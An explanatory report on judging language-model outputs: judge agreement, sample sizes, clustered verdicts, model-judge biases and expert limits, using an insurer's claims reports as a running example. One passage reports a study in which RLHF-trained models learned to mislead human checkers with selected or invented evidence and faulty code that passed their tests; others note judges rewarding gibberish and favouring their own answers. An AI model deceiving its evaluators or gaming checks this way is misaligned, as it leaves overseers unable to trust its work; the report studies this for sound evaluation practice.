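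Agreement among judges doesn't show that they can recognise quality, because they may share a bias. Yang and colleagues report that, when lawyers compared legal memos, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers 66.2% of the time. The lawyers matched the intended order at almost the same rate, 66.9%. But a shared liking for longer documents would produce the same agreement, so neither more lawyers nor a higher kappa would have settled whether they were recognising quality. Changing the suspected cue, as the test with reversed lengths did, is a better check.

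### Noise or a difference of taste

Low agreement is just as ambiguous. Research on marking has dealt with this problem for decades. In a well-known study, *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), 53 readers graded 300 papers by first-year college students. The readers included English teachers, scientists, editors, lawyers and business executives, and the researchers deliberately let them apply their own standards. There were nine possible grades, and 94% of the papers received at least seven different ones. Every paper received at least five.

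That result slightly overstates the disagreement, because with 53 readers a few unusual verdicts are enough to spread a paper across seven grades. The median correlation between pairs of readers, 0.31, is a better measure. More than half of the variation in grades came from random error or the preferences of individual readers. The rest reflected substantial agreement about which papers were good, along with five "schools of thought" that accounted for most of the systematic differences between readers.

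Averaging removes the random part. If two readers correlate at *r*, the reliability of the average of *k* readers is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

With *r* at 0.31, the average of nine readers' grades reaches a reliability of 0.80. But averaging doesn't remove preferences that the whole panel shares. Nine English teachers might give very stable grades that a panel of editors would dispute.

Evaluators should be slow to conclude that judges fall into groups with different standards, though. In *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, Torgerson and Green (1950) looked for such groups among 20 readers of 38 essays. They found considerable agreement overall and three weak groups, which they warned might have arisen by chance.

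Expert readers do sometimes agree. *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School* (1968) describes an experiment in which professors at 16 law schools marked the same 80 answers to a question on contract law and agreed closely. They all taught the same course, and the question presumably left less room for taste than a student essay marked by both a chemist and a business executive.

Experts also disagree with themselves. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) describes nine experts who scored business proposals on qualities such as innovativeness and market size, then rescored some of them about three months later. Of the repeated scores, 37.5% stayed the same, 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one. These shares are all multiples of one eighth, so the sample may have been tiny, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

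Lin and colleagues also tried to train a small language model to predict each expert's scores. Giving the model the expert's stated criteria as well as their background made the predictions worse for seven of the nine experts. The researchers think this suggests that experts can't fully put their standards into words. But a stronger model might have made better use of the criteria, and the experts may partly have been rationalising, since they wrote the criteria down after scoring. Still, asking two judges for their criteria may not reveal why they disagree.

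A more direct way to separate noise from taste is to show each judge some pairs twice, with a gap between them. Suppose, as an invented example, that judges repeat their own verdict 82% of the time. This is what would happen if each had a settled view of every pair and voted against it by mistake 10% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² is 0.82. Two judges with identical views would then also agree 82% of the time. If they agree on only 71%, they must hold different views of some pairs. Calling the share on which their views match *v*,

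0.71 = 0.82 × v + 0.18 × (1 − v),

which makes *v* about 83%. The two judges really differ on about one pair in six, and the rest of the disagreement is error.

How to handle disagreement depends on the question. If judges are counting factual errors, there is a right answer, and clearer instructions or more time should help them agree on it. If they are choosing the more moving story, Kraus and Kroll recommend keeping the disagreement and analysing it, because forcing a consensus on such a question can repeat what happened in the television study.

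### How many comparisons to collect

For a comparison between two models, the usual starting point is a formula for the number of independent verdicts. It assumes that the new model's true win rate is *p* and that the evaluator wants to tell it apart from 50%:

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

The formula limits both false alarms and missed differences. If the models are equally good, chance typically moves the win rate about 0.5/√n away from 50%. The evaluator calls a result significant only if the win rate is at least 1.96 times that distance from 50%, so equal models produce a false alarm 5% of the time. To detect a real difference in 80% of studies, the true win rate must lie a further 0.84 times that distance beyond the significance threshold. Statisticians call this 80% the power of the study. Setting the distance from 50% to *p* equal to (1.96 + 0.84) × 0.5/√n and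 solving for *n* gives the formula.

| True win rate | Lead in Elo points | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 147 | 47 |
| 63% | 92 | 114 |
| 60% | 70 | 194 |
| 55% | 35 | 782 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,898 |

Halving the gap between two models' win rates roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to detect it. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which Labenz remembered as a 70 to 30 preference, would take about 50 comparisons to detect. The 56.8% win rate that OpenAI reported for GPT-4.5 on creative queries would take 422.

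These numbers include only decisive verdicts. If judges call a fifth of the pairs a tie, the evaluator needs 978 comparisons to get 782 decisive ones.

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, applied a stricter version of the formula, with 90% power, to votes from Chatbot Arena. Of 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes each, six had win rates within 10 points of even. The median distance from even among those six was 7.2 points, which would take 506 votes to detect. Half of the 34 pairs were at least 32 points from even and needed about 26 votes or fewer. Small samples work when one model is far better, so people get used to them and then use the same sample size to compare two successive releases.

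Lee recommends running a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements to estimate the gap, then calculating the full sample from that. If a pilot of 50 gives a win rate of 56%, the full study needs 731 comparisons. But the margin of error on that win rate runs from 42% to 70%. If the true win rate is 70%, the study needs 66 comparisons; if it is 51%, the study needs 26,300; and if it is 42%, the new model is worse. A pilot is good for finding unclear instructions and broken tasks, but it is safer to base the sample size on the smallest gain worth having. An insurer that would switch models only for a win rate of 60% needs 194 independent comparisons, whatever the pilot showed.

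Lee also asks whether an evaluator can use fewer judgements by focusing on the most revealing types of prompt. This helps only if the difference between the models is concentrated in a few types. If the difference is spread thinly over all of them, no allocation does much better than sampling each type in proportion to its share of the work.

The evaluator should collect the planned number of judgements before testing the result. If two models are equally good, someone who tests at five equally spaced stages and stops at the first significant result will report a gain about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

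### Judges who don't read, or can't tell

The formula also assumes that every verdict carries information about the models. In practice, some judges skim, and others read carefully but can't see the difference. If the display order is random, both kinds are in effect flipping a coin, which pulls the win rate toward 50%:

observed win rate = 0.5 + (share of informative verdicts) × (true win rate − 0.5)

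Suppose careful, competent judges would prefer the new model 70% of the time, but only a quarter of the verdicts come from such judges and the rest are random. The observed win rate is then 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 55%, and the evaluator needs 782 comparisons instead of 47, nearly 17 times as many. If a share *s* of the verdicts is informative, the study needs roughly 1/*s*² times as many comparisons as it would if all of them were. If half the verdicts are informative, it needs about four times as many.

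Judges may skim even when they are acting in good faith. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues had five people compare eight texts in every possible pairing (28 pairs) and judge each pair on a list of criteria. The supervised task took an hour on average. Three of the five found it tedious or exhausting, and some admitted to skimming. Five people are too few to show how common this is, but a long session of similar texts clearly encourages skimming.

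Dilution also lowers agreement between judges. If the informative judges all agree with one another and the others flip coins, kappa is about *s*², where *s* is the share of verdicts that are informative. When a quarter are informative, kappa is 0.06, close to the 0.08 that lay readers reached on the quality of prompted passages. But attentive readers with very different tastes could also produce a kappa of 0.08, so kappa alone doesn't show that the lay readers were careless.

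Planted pairs help tell the two apart. The evaluator adds some pairs in which one answer has an obvious fault, such as a report about the wrong customer. If only a quarter of the judges pay attention and the rest guess, the panel will pick the sound answer 62.5% of the time. Attentive judges will nearly always pick it, whatever their taste in prose. However, planted pairs measure only attention, since noticing the wrong customer's name takes less skill than noticing a weak argument.

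Dividing the observed gap by *s* recovers the true preference (0.05/0.25 = 0.20), but it also multiplies the margin of error by four, so the correction doesn't make up for too small a sample. It is better to drop the verdicts of judges who fail the planted pairs, under a rule fixed before the study starts. Dropping judges for disagreeing with the majority is a mistake because it removes real differences of taste along with the noise. The rule should also allow some errors, since METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that their projects had already merged.

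Experts can cost less in total than lay readers, even though each comparison costs more. At the fine-tuning experiment's rates, a comparison costs $7.50 with an expert and roughly 90 cents with a lay reader. If all the expert verdicts and a quarter of the lay ones were informative, detecting a 70% preference would cost about $350 with experts and $700 with lay readers. Both shares are assumptions, so an evaluator would want to estimate them before choosing a panel based on cost.

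### Several verdicts on the same task

Verdicts on the same task aren't independent. If a model misreads a request, everyone who judges its answer will probably mark it down, and the ninth judge adds little to what the first eight showed. Statisticians measure the overlap with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if verdicts on the same task are no more alike than verdicts on different tasks, and 1 if they are always identical. With *m* verdicts per task and a correlation of ρ,

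effective number of verdicts = total verdicts / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

With GDPval's nine verdicts per task and a ρ of 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 8 × 0.3, or 3.4, so the 1,980 verdicts on each model are equivalent to about 582 independent ones. The margin of error on a win rate near 50% grows from 2.2 points to 4.1. The 0.3 is a reasonable guess. The graders' 71% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.4 between verdicts on the same deliverable, and most pairs of verdicts on a task concern different attempts by the model, so they should correlate somewhat less.

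The same budget buys much more information when it covers more tasks:

| Tasks | Verdicts per task | Divisor | Worth in independent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 9 | 3.4 | 582 |
| 660 | 3 | 1.6 | 1,238 |
| 1,980 | 1 | 1 | 1,980 |

A single task can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent verdicts, here about 3.3, however many judges look at it. One verdict per task is therefore the most efficient design if tasks are cheap. But tasks like GDPval's are not cheap, and the evaluator needs two or more verdicts on at least some tasks to measure agreement.

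Automated benchmarks have the same problem when their questions come in groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, looked at DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and allowing for the shared passages gave 1.34, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions. Such underestimates seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Getting the reported precision would then take roughly three to six times as much data.

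Miller also points out a saving. When two models attempt the same questions, they tend to find the same ones hard, and analysing the difference question by question cancels that shared difficulty:

standard error of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

SE₁ and SE₂ are the two models' standard errors. In METR's maintainer study, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about 9.8 points if their results were uncorrelated. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce it to 6.9, the same reduction as doubling the number of tasks. Pairwise comparisons already benefit in this way, because each verdict compares two answers to the same request.

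### Judges who see many tasks

Verdicts by the same judge are also correlated. Someone who dislikes bullet points will mark down a model that uses them in task after task. Lee checked the Chatbot Arena votes and found no sign that repeated prompts distorted the margins, because hardly any prompt appears twice, but that check doesn't cover people who vote many times.

To see how much this matters, split the uncertainty in a win rate into its sources:

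SE² = (variance between tasks / number of tasks) + (variance between judges / number of judges) + (remaining variance / number of verdicts)

Suppose that the 1,980 verdicts on 220 tasks in the earlier example came from 30 judges, whose personal win rates for the new model differ with a standard deviation of 10 points. Accounting for differences between judges as well as tasks raises the standard error from 2.1 points to about 2.8. If three judges had given all the verdicts, it would be about 6 points, and collecting more verdicts from those three would hardly reduce it.

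Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on real ratings in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They used datasets in which people had labelled conversations or comments as, for example, unsafe or toxic, and each rater had an identifier. From these ratings they built two artificial models. Model A answered as the human raters did, and model B did the same but with 30% of its answers randomly altered. Since A is better by construction, the researchers could measure how many ratings a test needs to detect the difference. They repeatedly drew random samples from the data, in one version tracking who had rated what and in the other treating every rating as coming from a new person.

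Ignoring the raters' identities made the evidence look stronger than it was. On 350 conversations that all 123 raters had labelled, 5,000 ratings gave a p-value (the probability of such a large gap if the models were equal) of 0.019 without identities and 0.045 with them. On a set of social media comments, which people had rated in batches of 20, the test of the models' accuracy needed 500 ratings without identities and 2,500 with them. The true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 10, because the researchers tried only a fixed list of numbers of ratings, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. For some other measures, the number needed only doubled.

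The same line of research often recommends more raters per item, because it scores a model by how well it matches the spread of human opinion on each item, and a few ratings give a poor picture of that spread. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), the smallest sufficient budgets for several datasets used 50 or 100 ratings per item. The advice to spread verdicts over many tasks still applies to an evaluator who wants an overall win rate, because they don't need to know precisely how opinion divides on any one task. They would need that precision to find out whether a particular joke splits the public.

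An evaluator should give every judge an identifier, limit how many verdicts each contributes, and calculate the margin of error by resampling whole tasks and whole judges. Software now handles much of this. For example, the Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates standard errors for grouped data and the sample size a study needs.

### Reporting a null result

Suppose the insurer's judges compare 200 pairs of reports, with a different claim and a different judge for each pair, and the new model wins 104. Its win rate is 52%, with a margin of error from 45% to 59%, or from 34 Elo points behind to 63 ahead. Reporting "no significant difference" would be accurate but misleading, because that range includes the 56.8% win rate that GPT-4.5 achieved on OpenAI's creative queries. Lee argues that many disappointing results like this come from studies too small to detect the gain, and recommends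 publishing the smallest gap the study could reliably detect, which here is a win rate of about 60%.

The evaluator should calculate the smallest detectable gain from the design, before seeing the results. Once the results are in, the interval shows which gains remain plausible. If the 200 verdicts had covered only 40 claims, with five judges each and a correlation of 0.3, they would carry as much information as 91 independent verdicts. The interval would run from 42% to 62%, and the smallest detectable win rate would be 64% or 65%.

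Claiming that two models are equally good takes a different test. The evaluator first decides which win rates are too close to 50% to matter, say 45% to 55%, and the whole margin of error has to fall inside those bounds. If the models really are equal, a study needs about 1,050 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of passing this test, more than the 782 needed to detect a win rate of 55%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift* fixes its bounds in advance, which prevents researchers from widening them to fit the result.

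It also adds two checks that work equally well with human judges. One compares two samples from the same model, where any significant difference is a false alarm. *evalci* notes that two runs of one model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. The other includes cases with a known difference, to confirm that the method can detect it. For the insurer, these could be pairs in which one report is missing a paragraph the customer needs.

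A useful report of the insurer's result might read: "The new model won 52% of 200 comparisons (95% interval 45% to 59%), each on a different claim with one judge. The study could reliably detect a win rate of 60% or more. Judges chose the complete report in 46 of 50 planted pairs, and split 26 to 24 when both reports came from the same model." A reader who would switch only for a win rate of 60% can reasonably stay with the current model, because the interval ends at 59%. A reader who would switch for 55% can't tell from this result whether to do so, and would need about 780 comparisons to find out.

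## Judging when experts are too few or cannot check the work

The insurer would need about 780 independent verdicts to detect a 55% win rate, and collecting them would take its experienced claims handlers away from their regular work. A model judge could compare that many pairs overnight, but before relying on one, the evaluator has to find out how its verdicts differ from the handlers', which still takes some of the handlers' time. On some tasks, no amount of expert time would be enough, because the experts can no longer tell whether the output is right.

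### How a model judge works

A model judge receives a prompt containing the original request, one or two outputs, any reference files, and a question or a rubric. It can write out a verdict with reasons, or the evaluator can read the verdict from the model's probabilities. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) used the probabilities to judge pairs of short stories in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*. They ended the prompt just before the model would name the winning story, A or B, and recorded the probability it gave to each letter as the next word. Then they swapped the stories and averaged the two results, which cancels any preference for one position.

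OpenAI trained a GPT-5-based grader for GDPval to compare a model's deliverable with a professional's as an expert would. Patwardhan and colleagues report that it agreed with a human expert 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8%.

### Why 66% is further from 71% than it looks

Each expert picks the better deliverable about 82% of the time, going by their agreement with one another. If the grader's errors are independent of theirs, and it picks the better deliverable a share *g* of the time, then

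0.657 = 0.822 × g + 0.178 × (1 − g),

which makes *g* about 74%. One expert is therefore wrong on 18% of the pairs and the grader on 26%. Experts can also outvote one another's mistakes, so a majority of three is right about 92% of the time. Running the same grader three times helps much less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes.

The agreement rate also leaves out which model a judge's mistakes favor, so of two judges with the same rate, one may be safe to use and the other not. Suppose that experts split 50 to 50 between an old and a new model on 100 pairs, and that two model judges each agree with them on 66. The first judge's 34 disagreements go 17 each way, so the new model's win rate is still 50%. The second judge picks the new model in 22 pairs where experts picked the old one, and the old model in 12 where experts picked the new one. This gives the new model a 60% win rate, a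 lead of 70 Elo points, though it is no better.

Averaging over many models also hides how the grader's agreement with experts varied. Agreement was highest on the work of less capable models, which is easy to tell from a professional's. GPT-4o's win rate was 12.5%, so if we ignore ties, a program that always voted for the professional would agree with the experts on about 87% of GPT-4o's comparisons. The grader agreed with experts less on the work of OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues connect to evidence that models often favour their own answers. The grader is thus weakest when comparing two of OpenAI's best models, which is where a developer would most like to save money on experts.

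The grader also lacks tools that an expert has. It has no internet access, can run only Python, lacks some fonts, and struggles with sounds other than speech, so OpenAI marked 12 of the 220 public tasks as ungradable. OpenAI doesn't consider the grader a full substitute for experts.

### How many expert verdicts a judge can save

An evaluator can still combine a few expert verdicts with many cheap ones. Experts judge a random sample of the pairs, the model judges all of them, and the evaluator uses the overlap to remove the model's lean:

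corrected win rate = experts' rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all pairs − judge's rate on the sample)

The best value of λ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. If the verdicts split about evenly, this is twice the agreement rate minus one, or 0.32 for a judge with 66% agreement. Suppose that experts prefer the insurer's new model in 52% of 200 pairs, and the judge prefers it in 59% of the same pairs and 60% of all 5,000. The corrected rate is 52% + 0.32 × (60% − 59%), or 52.3%. The judge's 60% barely changes the result because the overlap shows that most of its margin above 50% comes from the judge's lean toward the new model.

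The saving depends steeply on agreement. With unlimited free verdicts from the judge, *n* expert verdicts become worth *n*/(1 − λ²):

| Judge's agreement with one expert | λ | What 200 expert verdicts become worth |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.32 | 223 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 267 |
| 85% | 0.70 | 392 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 1,053 |

A judge as good as GDPval's grader would therefore let the insurer use about a tenth fewer expert verdicts. Expert errors partly limit this saving. If each expert is right only 82% of the time, even a judge that was always right would agree with one expert only 82% of the time, and would make 200 expert verdicts as useful as about 340. On tasks where experts rarely disagree, a good model judge can save far more.

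### Model judges resemble lay readers more than experts

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 to 25 questions in each field. GPT-4, the judge, agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. The dietitians agreed with one another 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%. GPT-4 agreed with lay users 80% of the time in both fields.

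The experts' written reasons help explain the gap. The experts rejected answers with outdated dietary claims or premature diagnoses, faults that GPT-4 often overlooked. GPT-4 also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, whereas several experts worried that too much detail would confuse or alarm a patient. Telling GPT-4 to act as an expert raised its agreement with the experts by 4 percentage points in each field, which is only one question out of 25.

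Like GPT-4, the 11 models tested as judges in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) are long out of date, but the study is still useful for its breadth. Each model judged over 70,000 items from 20 datasets that people had already judged, using the instructions given to the human raters where these survived. GPT-4o's kappa with the human verdicts was 0.84 on a test of which answer follows an instruction better, but 0.58 on an adversarial version of the same test. On one set of conversations that people had rated for safety, it was −0.24, worse than chance, although single human raters didn't match the combined human rating well either (0.27). Across all the datasets with yes-or-no or category verdicts, GPT-4o's kappa averaged 0.28.

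The models sometimes refused to judge sensitive material or explained the issue instead of giving a verdict, and the researchers replaced these replies with random verdicts. This lowers some of the safety scores but can't produce a clearly negative kappa.

No model was best at judging every quality, and asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably help. When people rated on a graded scale, all 11 models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. The models also agreed with people less on machine-written text than on human-written text, though comparing models requires judging machine-written text. Bavaresco and colleagues recommend testing a model against human verdicts on the particular task before using it as a judge. They also warn that a model and a person may agree because they share a bias.

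In the fine-tuning experiment, lay readers saw only about a fifth of the quality gain that trained writers saw. A judge that resembles lay readers could miss just as much. It might stand in reasonably well for the customers who read the insurer's help pages, but poorly for the specialists who check the insurer's medical claims.

### One rubric or many small questions

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compared five ways of getting a model to match experts' scores for single outputs. The simplest put the experts' whole rubric into one prompt. Two others split the rubric up. One, used for work with a list of required facts, had the model check one item at a time. The other, used for essays and answers to harmful requests, had another model break the rubric into sub-qualities, and the researchers tuned the weight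 of each on AI-written examples. The last two methods rewrote the prompt automatically, one by asking a model for a more detailed rubric and the other by searching for better instructions.

The table gives each judge's average distance from the experts' score, as a share of the scale. Lower is better.

| Work graded | How the rubric was split | GPT-4.1, whole | GPT-4.1, split | Claude 3.5 Haiku, whole | Claude 3.5 Haiku, split |
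|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | Sub-qualities | 13.4% | 13.6% | 13.6% | 18.0% |
| Answers to harmful requests | Sub-qualities | 9.8% | 23.5% | 13.3% | 38.7% |
| Biology answers | One item at a time | 12.0% | 14.4% | 26.3% | 15.5% |
| AI agents ordering DNA | One item at a time | 3.8% | 8.6% | 6.0% | 8.1% |

Splitting the rubric never helped GPT-4.1, and it helped Haiku, a smaller model, only with the biology answers, where each rubric item was a definite point that an answer either contained or didn't. Dev and colleagues suspect that small models struggle to apply many criteria at once. The two methods that rewrote the prompt were mostly no better than the plain rubric and sometimes much worse, perhaps because the automatic search fitted its instructions to artificial examples.

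The whole-rubric judge also compared well with non-experts. Three administrative assistants' essay scores differed from the experts' by 15.9% on average, and three research assistants' biology scores differed by 18.7%. GPT-4.1 came closer to the experts on both, but its lead on biology was not significant after allowing for differences between individual graders. By a rough estimate, it used less than a thousandth as much time and money.

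The test probably overstates the judges' ability, because schoolchildren wrote the essays and Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, wrote the biology answers. Faults in such work are easier to spot than faults in a leading model's report. The study also included only five judge models, four of them from OpenAI, and none was trained to reason at length.

### Model judges of prose

Judges have most trouble when neither output contains an obvious mistake. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) built a set of 1,800 pairs of texts, two-thirds in English and the rest in Chinese, in genres from advertising copy to poetry. Twenty models wrote the texts. The researchers removed texts with serious errors, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. The set includes only pairs for which at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text and the scores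 differed by at least a point.

Fourteen model judges picked the annotators' choice 53.9% of the time on average, where chance is 50%. On the English pairs, Doubao-1.5-Pro reached 68.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 65.7%, while OpenAI's o3 got 48.1%. Models trained to reason at length had no consistent advantage. These judges are from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Ying and colleagues don't report how often another human expert would agree with the annotators, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall comes from the difficulty of the pairs.

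Their results for single genres are imprecise. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80% on English poems and 35% on English scripts, but the percentages imply only about 25 pairs of poems and 23 of scripts, so each score has a standard error of 8 to 10 points. The weakness on scripts is probably more than noise, because 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% there. However, all the judges saw the same few pairs, which may be unusual.

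The abstract contrasts the judges with reward models that reason before they score (a reward model scores outputs during another model's training), and reports 81.8% for these models. That is the English score of the best of the three tested. The other two scored 56.8% and 62.5%, so the average is 67%. Training a small model specifically to judge can evidently work, but evaluators have to test the particular judge, since others of the same design were far weaker.

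Some AI judges reward bad writing. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) describes experiments by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at LMU Munich, on OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. He started with three plain sentences about a man walking down a rainy street and seeing a surveillance camera. He then replaced the wording step by step with references to the body, film-noir atmosphere and technical jargon, and asked the models to rate each version out of 10 for literary quality. They gave high marks even to near-gibberish such as "eschaton pooling in existential void beneath fluorescent hum". Turning on the models' reasoning didn't fix this. Adding similar nonsense to an argument also changed the models' verdict on it, sometimes for better and sometimes for worse.

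The Star reports neither average scores nor human ratings of the same sentences. Henry Shevlin, a Cambridge researcher who was not involved, doubted that people are so different. He still thought people could exploit the effect where there is little human oversight, such as at journals that use language models to review submissions. An evaluator faces a similar risk even if nobody intends to cheat. If a developer trains a writing model against a judge that scores this gibberish highly, the model will learn to write more of it, and its scores will rise.

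Surge AI describes something similar in EQ-Bench, a creative writing leaderboard that uses Claude 3.7 as its judge. In one example, the judge preferred a story so full of metaphors that the company's expert readers found it close to parody. The judge scored nine qualities and rated the rival story better at avoiding "poetic overload" and verbosity. But it gave the overwritten story a strong lead on the other seven, which outweighed the fault that the experts thought decisive.

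Surge AI says that EQ-Bench agreed with expert writers "as little as 43%" of the time. The vendor published this figure to introduce its own rival leaderboard, for which its expert writers made over 5,000 blind comparisons. The wording suggests that 43% was the lowest of several results. The company doesn't say how many pairs the figure is based on or how often the writers agreed with one another. If it came from 100 pairs, random guessing could easily have produced it. The examples are better evidence than the percentage, although the company chose those too.

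### What training does to a judge's taste

Chatbot training makes a model's prose more predictable. If it also made the model favor predictable prose when judging, the model would give a new model no credit for writing more originally. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this on two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers have published a version from each stage of training. Every version wrote stories and judged pairs of stories from the other family.

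The writing became more predictable, but the judges' preferences hardly changed. When the prompt asked which story was better, training raised no judge's preference for the more predictable one by as much as 1 percentage point. Even for the pairs that differed most, the data rule out a rise of more than about 5 points.

Training made some judges respond more to a story's length and its position on the page. The judges also compared stories with copies whose words were in random order. When asked which was "better", every version chose the real story at least 88% of the time. When asked which was "more creative", the untrained versions still chose the real story, but no trained version did so reliably. Most trained versions chose the same position whatever the text, and one picked the scrambled copy 87% of the time. Judges at every stage of training also did poorly when one of the stories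 was written for a different prompt, preferring the story that fitted the prompt only 50% to 70% of the time.

Larger models may not share these faults, but the scrambled-text test is easy enough to run on any judge. The experiment can't show whether judges favour their own family, because each family judged only the other's stories.

Reading a judge's explanations does not replace such tests. In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) had the model DeepSeek R1 rate literary passages, then degraded them one feature at a time. The model's reasoning praised vocabulary, yet simplifying the vocabulary lowered its scores by only 0.4 points out of 10, against 2.8 for simplifying the structure. In a set of 30 texts, it also recognised six by author or title, all of them literature or celebrated journalism. Within those groups, it gave higher average scores to the texts it recognised. The sample is tiny, but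 a judge that knows a passage's reputation is a poor choice for comparing new writing with famous writing.

### When the experts reach their limit

In medicine, the use of expert verdicts as the standard for model judges was already in doubt by 2025. In OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), a language model scores answers to 5,000 health conversations against criteria written by 262 doctors. OpenAI also asked doctors to write the best answers they could. Those working without AI scored well below the models. Those who started from model answers improved on the ones from September 2024 models but not on the ones from April 2025 models.

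Doctors may still be able to judge these answers even though they did not improve them, because judging an answer and improving it are different skills. Plenty of people can tell which of two violinists is better without being able to play. The best of the April models, o3, scored only about 60%, so the doctors' written criteria identified a lot that was missing from its answers. The doctors who rewrote the answers didn't add what was missing, perhaps because writing long chat replies is not part of their normal work. The result does mean that a single doctor's rewrite is no longer a good reference answer. It also makes the human baseline less useful, since a model that already scores above the doctors could still improve a great deal.

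Training a model on human approval can make people more likely to accept its wrong answers. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models this way, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People then had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether each answer was correct, on questions about long texts and on programming problems. They approved more answers after the training, but the answers were not correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

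If half of the answers are wrong both before and after training, a 24-point rise in the acceptance of wrong ones lifts the overall approval rate by 12 points. An evaluator who saw only the approval rate would report a gain. The trained models learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the tests people tended to try. They learned this without being told to deceive anyone, because the training rewarded approval and convincing answers won approval.

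The models were small by today's standards, and the judges had little time. A specialist with a full day would catch many more errors. But errors in a stronger model's argument are presumably harder to spot, and almost every developer trains on some form of human or model preference.

### Work that a machine can check

Mathematics shows how much easier it is to judge a result when a machine can check it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's model. The proof was 17 million lines long, but nobody needed to read it all because it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it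 as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, however persuasive the surrounding text sounds. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, and they have to trust the checking program, which also checks everyone else's proofs. Both take far less work than reading the proof.

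But a proof checker such as Lean gives only a pass or a fail. Five days after the first proof, a 76,000-line version appeared that was more than 200 times shorter. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he confirmed both with his own computer checks. Many mathematicians would count the shorter proof as a large improvement, yet both get the same pass from Lean. Readers still have to judge whether a proof explains why the theorem is true or contains an idea that helps with other problems.

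STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 partly for this reason. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), the programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. Each submission now needs a video in which an author explains the work. An author could rehearse an explanation without understanding much, so the video is a weaker check than Lean, but it tests the author's understanding, which Lean can't do.

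### Judging the insurer's reports

Software can check only part of most professional work. In an insurer's claims report, it can recompute the payment, compare names and dates with the claim file, and confirm that every quoted clause appears in the policy. The evaluator should run these checks first and report the results separately. Passing them is a minimum requirement, as with unit tests for code, and a report that passes may still give a customer bad advice.

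The next step is to break the remaining content into claims that someone can check. "The leak began before the policy started" is hard to assess from the report alone but easy if the report cites a dated photograph. So the evaluator asks both models to give a source for each factual claim, and judges mark each claim as supported, contradicted or without a source. RAND's unsuccessful splitting of essay rubrics replaced one impression of quality with several smaller ones, whereas these claims can be checked against the file. Someone still has to read the whole report, because a conclusion can be wrong even if every sentence before it is right.

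Judges also need enough time, references and tools. A person with only five minutes will probably judge a report by how it sounds. The claims handlers should have the full file, a calculator and the freedom to look things up. A model judge should have the same, along with software that can open every attachment.

Even careful experts miss errors, but an evaluator can estimate how many by having two experts independently list the errors in the same batch of reports. Suppose the first finds 12, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second expert caught half of the first one's errors, so the 10 on the second list are probably about half of the total. That suggests about 20 errors, of which the two experts together found 16. If some errors are much harder to see than others, the true total is higher. If a new model has fewer known errors but a smaller share of them appears on both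 lists, it may only be making mistakes that are harder to find.

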